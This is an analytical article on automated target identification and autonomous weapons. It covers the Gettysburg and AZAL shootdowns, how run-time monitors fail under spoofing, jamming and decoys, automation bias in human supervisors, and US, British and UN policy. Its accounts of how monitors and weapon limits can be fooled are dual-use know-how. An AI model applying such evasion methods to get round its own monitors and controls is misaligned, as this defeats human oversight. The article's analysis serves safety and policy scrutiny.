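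The crew's ignorance of the IFF fault was a bigger problem than the fault itself. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who came on duty at a shift change did not know about the fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts, and others on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The example of the 1,000 tracks shows how much such a false belief can matter. Suppose that every track that isn't hostile is friendly, that hostile aircraft never answer IFF, and that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If the crew acts only on tracks that the classifier flags and that also stay silent, about 9.5 hostile tracks and one friendly track remain, so 91 per cent of the alarms are right. If the ship's own IFF then fails, every friendly aircraft appears silent and the check removes no false alarms. Only 32 per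 cent of the alarms are then right, but a crew that doesn't know about the failure will still act as if 91 per cent were.

Monitors in general can fail without anyone noticing. Engineers can often accept a safeguard whose failure is obvious, because people then stop relying on it. If a ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system regularly interrogated a friendly aircraft whose position the crew already knew, a missing reply would reveal the fault before anyone had to make a decision.

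The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, and neither responsible nor prudent. They did not accept his equipment as an excuse. The officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first reports of friendly fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the IFF and data-link faults. Training would have helped the Gettysburg, which had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group, but it would not have fixed software that attaches an IFF reply to the wrong track. The omission matters for other ships because a Navy officer told reporters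 that the IFF software problem was not confined to cruisers. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

Three days later, on 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijani Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in Russia crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 found that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, but investigators had not determined where the fragments came from, according to TRT World's *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash* (2025).

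Russia has admitted more than that report establishes. In October 2025 President Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft. He cited technical malfunctions in the air-defence system and Ukrainian drones in the area as factors. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system".

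That phrase covers very different failures. The software might have classified the airliner as a drone, an operator might have done so, or a missile might have launched unintentionally. A better classifier would help only with the first. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (Report, 2026) notes that preliminary findings also point to electronic warfare that disrupted the aircraft's communications. Jamming aimed at drones may also have hidden the airliner's identity or position from the battery, making it harder to recognise, but no published finding establishes this.

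According to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026), investigators had received all the expert assessments they needed by March 2026, including data on navigation systems, and expected to present final conclusions within months.

### Image recognition away from its test conditions

The shootdowns involved radar and radio. Armed forces also use learned models to find vehicles and weapons in drone and satellite images. Two public statements from the early 2020s indicate how badly such models can perform in unfamiliar conditions.

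In 2021 a U.S. Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental model that had looked for a single missile from one angle and then had to find several missiles from another. He said its accuracy was about 25 per cent and its confidence was 90 per cent. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers recognised a tank in an image 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition programme. In snow, the software's recognition rate fell below 30 per cent.

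Neither statement came with a published test, and both are too old to describe the models of 2026. Armed forces seldom release such measurements. The old figures are still useful as a warning about which measurements to ask for. A recognition rate for tanks, for instance, is of little use without the rate at which the model mistakes other things for tanks. If snow cuts the catch rate in the 1,000-track example to 30 per cent and wrong flags stay at 2 per cent, 13 per cent of the alarms are right. The share is lower still if the snow also makes the model classify snow-covered lorries as tanks.

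A monitor that checks for low confidence would probably have missed the Air Force model's errors, as with the confident mistakes in the previous section. Testers therefore need to compare the model's confidence with its results separately for each season, viewing angle and type of sensor, including conditions missing from the training images.

Systems need separate tests for deliberate deception. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the GARD programme to develop defences against deceptive inputs, along with tools for evaluating those defences. In 2025 it followed with SABER, which is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy might, using both physical and digital methods. Such a team provides a better test than a fixed set of altered images because it can adapt its attacks to the defence. However, a system that passes may still fail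 against other attacks.

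## What a run-time monitor can and cannot enforce on a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The software that selects and attacks targets is the main controller. A monitor can hold it to limits that people set before launch, but only if the monitor can measure what those limits refer to.

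Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The orders might include these limits:

| Limit | What the monitor has to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside a given area | Position | Spoofing or drift shifts the area |
| Stop after 20 minutes | Time since launch | Little, if the weapon has its own clock |
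| Stay above 300 m until the attack | Height | A false altimeter reading |
| Stay below a given speed | Airspeed | A blocked probe |
| Break off if the radio link fails | Whether messages arrive | An enemy jams the link to stop the attack |
| Obey an order to abort | Whether a genuine order has arrived | Jamming blocks the order |
| Attack only tanks | What the object is | Camouflage, decoys and misleading patterns |
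| Spare anyone who surrenders | What a person intends | No sensor measures intentions |
| Avoid excessive harm to civilians | Who is nearby, and what the attack would achieve | No sensor measures military advantage |

### Area limits under spoofing

Suppose the commander approves attacks within a circle of radius 5 km. If a false satellite signal shifts the munition's reported position 3 km east, the monitor enforces a circle 3 km too far west. About 38 per cent of that circle is outside the approved area.

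The designer can use inertial navigation instead and shrink the circle as the position error grows. With the accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² from an earlier section, the error reaches 2.25 km five minutes after the last trusted position. The monitor can then permit attacks only within 2.75 km of the centre, which is 30 per cent of the approved area. After about seven and a half minutes, it has to forbid every attack, though better instruments would extend that time.

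The monitor also needs the target's position, which the weapon calculates from its own position and the direction and distance to the target. The Iranian launcher that shot down flight 752 had the wrong direction to its target, so an accurate position for the launcher would not have been enough to locate the target.

An area limit can make a classifier's alarms much more reliable. In the earlier example with 1,000 tracks, only a third of the alarms were right, because one object in 100 was hostile. If a commander picks an area where nine objects in ten are hostile, the same classifier is right in 99.8 per cent of its alarms. If spoofing then moves the weapon over a road where one vehicle in 100 is hostile, two alarms in three are false again, while the monitor still shows the weapon inside its area.

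Civilians may also enter the area after the commander has checked it, which is a good reason to combine an area limit with a short time limit. Where civilians are close to soldiers, even an accurate area limit may be too coarse to separate them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran.

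### Limits on what the weapon may attack

A monitor that enforces "attack only tanks" has to recognise tanks, and it usually has the same camera image as the classifier it checks. If the monitor uses a second neural network, it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. A geometric checker like the one in Perception Simplex can confirm that something solid is there, but not that it is a tank.

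Sometimes sensor data can't distinguish a permitted target from a prohibited one. Suppose a lorry full of ammunition and a lorry full of flour look identical to every sensor. By the theorem of Wan and colleagues, a monitor that permits attacks on at most 1 per cent of the flour lorries can permit attacks on at most 1 per cent of the ammunition lorries. A better algorithm would not help, but better information would, such as a report from someone who watched the lorry being loaded.

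Moving the targeting decision off the weapon can leave the monitor with even less to check. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is part of an autonomous weapon. If that software sends a munition only coordinates, a monitor on the munition can check whether they lie in the approved area, but it has no evidence about what is there.

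Designers can sometimes replace a limit based on a target's identity with one based on something measurable, such as speed. Many ballistic missiles come down at more than 1,000 m/s, whereas no airliner and hardly any fighter exceeds 800 m/s. A monitor that blocks shots at anything slower than 800 m/s would protect airliners without having to recognise them. The Patriot batteries in Iraq could not have fired on the two jets they shot down if they had had such a limit and accurate speed measurements. They also could not have fired on most cruise missiles or drones, which are often no faster than an airliner.

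A monitor can also veto shots at any aircraft whose transponder sends a friendly or civilian code. Encryption makes the friendly code hard to forge, but anyone can transmit a civilian code, so an enemy could use one to disguise an attack.

### When withholding fire is not a safe fallback

For an attacking weapon, withholding fire is often a safe recovery action. If a loitering munition breaks off an attack because its position is doubtful, the usual downside is that a target escapes. The munition still has to come down somewhere, so its designers need a way to disarm it and a safe place for it to land.

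If a weapon breaks off whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can stop it with a jammer. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links, so they have a strong incentive to drop this limit.

Withholding fire may cost lives when the weapon is defending people against a missile. Suppose a track has probability $q$ of being a missile that would kill $N$ people, and is otherwise an airliner with 176 people on board. If every shot hits, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

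$$q > \frac{176}{176 + N}.$$

The battery would need to be about 90 per cent sure before firing if the missile would kill 20 people, but only 37 per cent sure if it would kill 300 people on a ship. These thresholds are based only on expected deaths, and neither law nor military ethics lets a commander decide on that basis alone. But they show why "when in doubt, do not fire" is a poor definition of a safe state for missile defence.

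Like the taxiing aircraft in an earlier section, the battery may have no command that is safe in both possible cases. Waiting for more data helps only while there is time. A missile that the radar first detects 20 km away arrives in 80 seconds at 250 m/s and in 20 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

People can create better fallbacks before an attack by building shelters, closing the airspace to airliners or adding a short-range defence that can fire later. These measures lower the number of people at risk from a wrong decision, so they help even if identification doesn't improve.

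The Pentagon has applied similar reasoning to the approval of equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The rules for using these systems stay the same, but the memo prohibits the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Reviewers should count a new spoofing method as such a change, even though the system is the same.

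### Military flight tests

Publicly reported tests of AI-flown combat aircraft provide much more evidence about flying than about identifying targets. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the U.S. Air Force flew learned controllers on the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Such rapid revision is a main reason to use run-time assurance.

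In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The learned controllers had to follow the safety rules for training flights. Safety pilots on board could take over but didn't need to during the dogfights. The aircraft could also disengage the experimental software automatically when it exceeded set limits.

Those limits concern quantities an aircraft can measure, such as speed, acceleration and height. The X-62A fired no live weapons, and the published accounts of the dogfights describe no spoofing of its sensors. The controller also did not have to identify its opponent, because that was settled in advance.

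Uncrewed combat aircraft have since begun to fly. The U.S. Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In December 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied sensor data, and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Because the test used a known target on a cleared range, it could not measure how often the system would mistake an airliner for an enemy.

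National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo of 30 September 2026 that sets out a path to a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. A day later, the U.S. Army issued guidance intended to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", which would include artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

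The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 includes something close to a run-time assurance rule. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. As the circle example shows, a spoofed weapon could break this rule without detecting the violation.

The directive gives more weight to attacks on sensors than ASTM's aviation standard does. Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Testers must evaluate weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and developers must make any AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. After fielding, the responsible service must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require new tests.

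The Department of Defense, however, sets no maximum error rate. The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it says this does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable for missile defence, but it leaves the officials who approve each weapon to decide the most important number, the acceptable error rate. Demonstrating a low rate could also take an enormous amount of testing, as the 1.4 million friendly flights in the Patriot example showed.

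Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, before fielding, and again if the software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases are exempt from the senior review if they target objects rather than people and are used against attacks that come in large numbers or leave little time to respond. They must still meet the testing rules. The exemption makes sense because these systems have to act fast. But they also have the worst fallback, and air defences fired the missiles in all five shootdowns described in the previous section.

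The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version keeps that approach. A commander might exercise the required judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets.

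Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, but accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes in place.

### Changes to U.S. rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The update was due by 3 September. A news report later in September still described the 2023 text as current policy, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the update.

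Trump's memorandum requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system. This aim is partly sound, because an abort channel that an enemy can use is a serious weakness. But the Pentagon would then need its own dependable way to stop a malfunctioning system.

Some lawmakers fear that a quick revision will weaken the tests. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. According to his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause incidents with autonomous weapons. An adversary could do this by spoofing a weapon into attacking an ally, which ordinary accuracy tests would not cover.

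The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft defence bill would require a way for people to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how each weapon selected its targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence about error rates. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

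### British policy and the UN talks

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It stated that Britain had no such fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Like the American standard of appropriate human judgement, the British one doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The required involvement can depend on the weapon and where it operates, so two officers could apply the standard differently to the same system.

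States have discussed international rules on AI weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In early September 2026, U.S. and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the draft, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the talks. The deleted text required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and required a person to check certain AI-selected targets before an attack. Without the reliability requirement, states that buy such weapons would have less reason to publish or even measure the weapons' error rates. Removing the human check also removes a possible source of independent evidence about targets.

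At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, backed by 163 states, that had called for negotiations.

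Existing law still applies in the meantime. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The last three limits in the table at the start of this section come from duties like these and are the ones a monitor is least able to enforce.

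### The human supervisor as a monitor

A human supervisor can catch a classifier's mistake only with information that the classifier lacks, such as the list of departures from Tehran.

Experiments show that people often trust an automated aid even when better information is available. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with accurate instruments, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

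The classifier example shows what this could mean for a weapon. Its alarms covered 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 others. Suppose a supervisor approves 95 per cent of the attacks on hostile tracks. If the supervisor also rejects nine out of ten false alarms, 82 per cent of the approved attacks are on hostile tracks. If the supervisor instead accepts 65 per cent of the false alarms, as the students did with bad advice, the share falls to 41 per cent. The second figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the students were not trained officers.

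In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off as knowledge increased. A short introductory course could therefore make supervisors rely too much on AI. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

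Time pressure makes independent checking harder. Stephen Rice and colleagues found that people searching aerial photographs for military vehicles relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. Relying on an accurate aid is often sensible, but it leaves the supervisor less chance of catching its mistakes. According to Fakti, the U.S. military used Anthropic's AI in finding and destroying nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target. The published total does not show how much checking each target received.

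What the weapon does by default also matters, because a distracted supervisor prevents an attack that needs approval but allows one that goes ahead unless vetoed. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the response describes current practice.

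### Arguments about autonomous targeting

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could make fewer mistakes than people. Tired or frightened people misread good data, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine can also hold fire for longer, because it doesn't need to protect its own life. In 2018 the United States said at the UN talks that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate.

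The Vincennes case is good evidence for letting software check people's reports, but weaker evidence for letting software fire by itself, since software can also misclassify an aircraft, as Patriot did. Supporters of autonomous fire would need to show that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than trained crews on the same targets, including disguised ones. No published test has shown this. A software error can also recur in every weapon that runs the same version, whereas one crew's misreading usually affects one ship.

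A more cautious position, taken by Directive 3000.09, accepts autonomous weapons within bounds that people have tested and chosen. It suits a ship's defence against fast incoming missiles well, because the target's speed can be measured, the defended area is small, and waiting for a person could get the crew killed. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, takes a similar view in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He foresees AI determining which targets to hit, but only if people have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

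That confidence is hard to justify once the weapon has to find its targets among civilians. The tested bounds then include the classifier's behaviour, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. The argument for tested bounds is much less convincing where a monitor has to rely on the classifier than where it can measure the bounds independently.

Campaigners for a prohibition start from this weakness. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joins Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in warning of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Such a rule could still permit a ship to defend itself against missiles. It would prohibit weapons that have to decide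 whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender, decisions for which no independent measurement exists.

Verification is the main practical difficulty. A software update could remove the step in which a person approves each attack, and inspectors would see the same aircraft and missile. As Anews notes, public information already does not show how much people were involved in particular attacks. A prohibition would still give states a standard for their own procurement and grounds for demanding the records of an attack.

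Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might later prove critical to national defence. Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against this use, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any lawful use.

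Amodei's objection would weaken as models improve, and some classifiers may already perform well on a narrow set of targets. But better models would not help when a lawful target and an unlawful one give the sensors the same data, as with the lorries of flour and ammunition.
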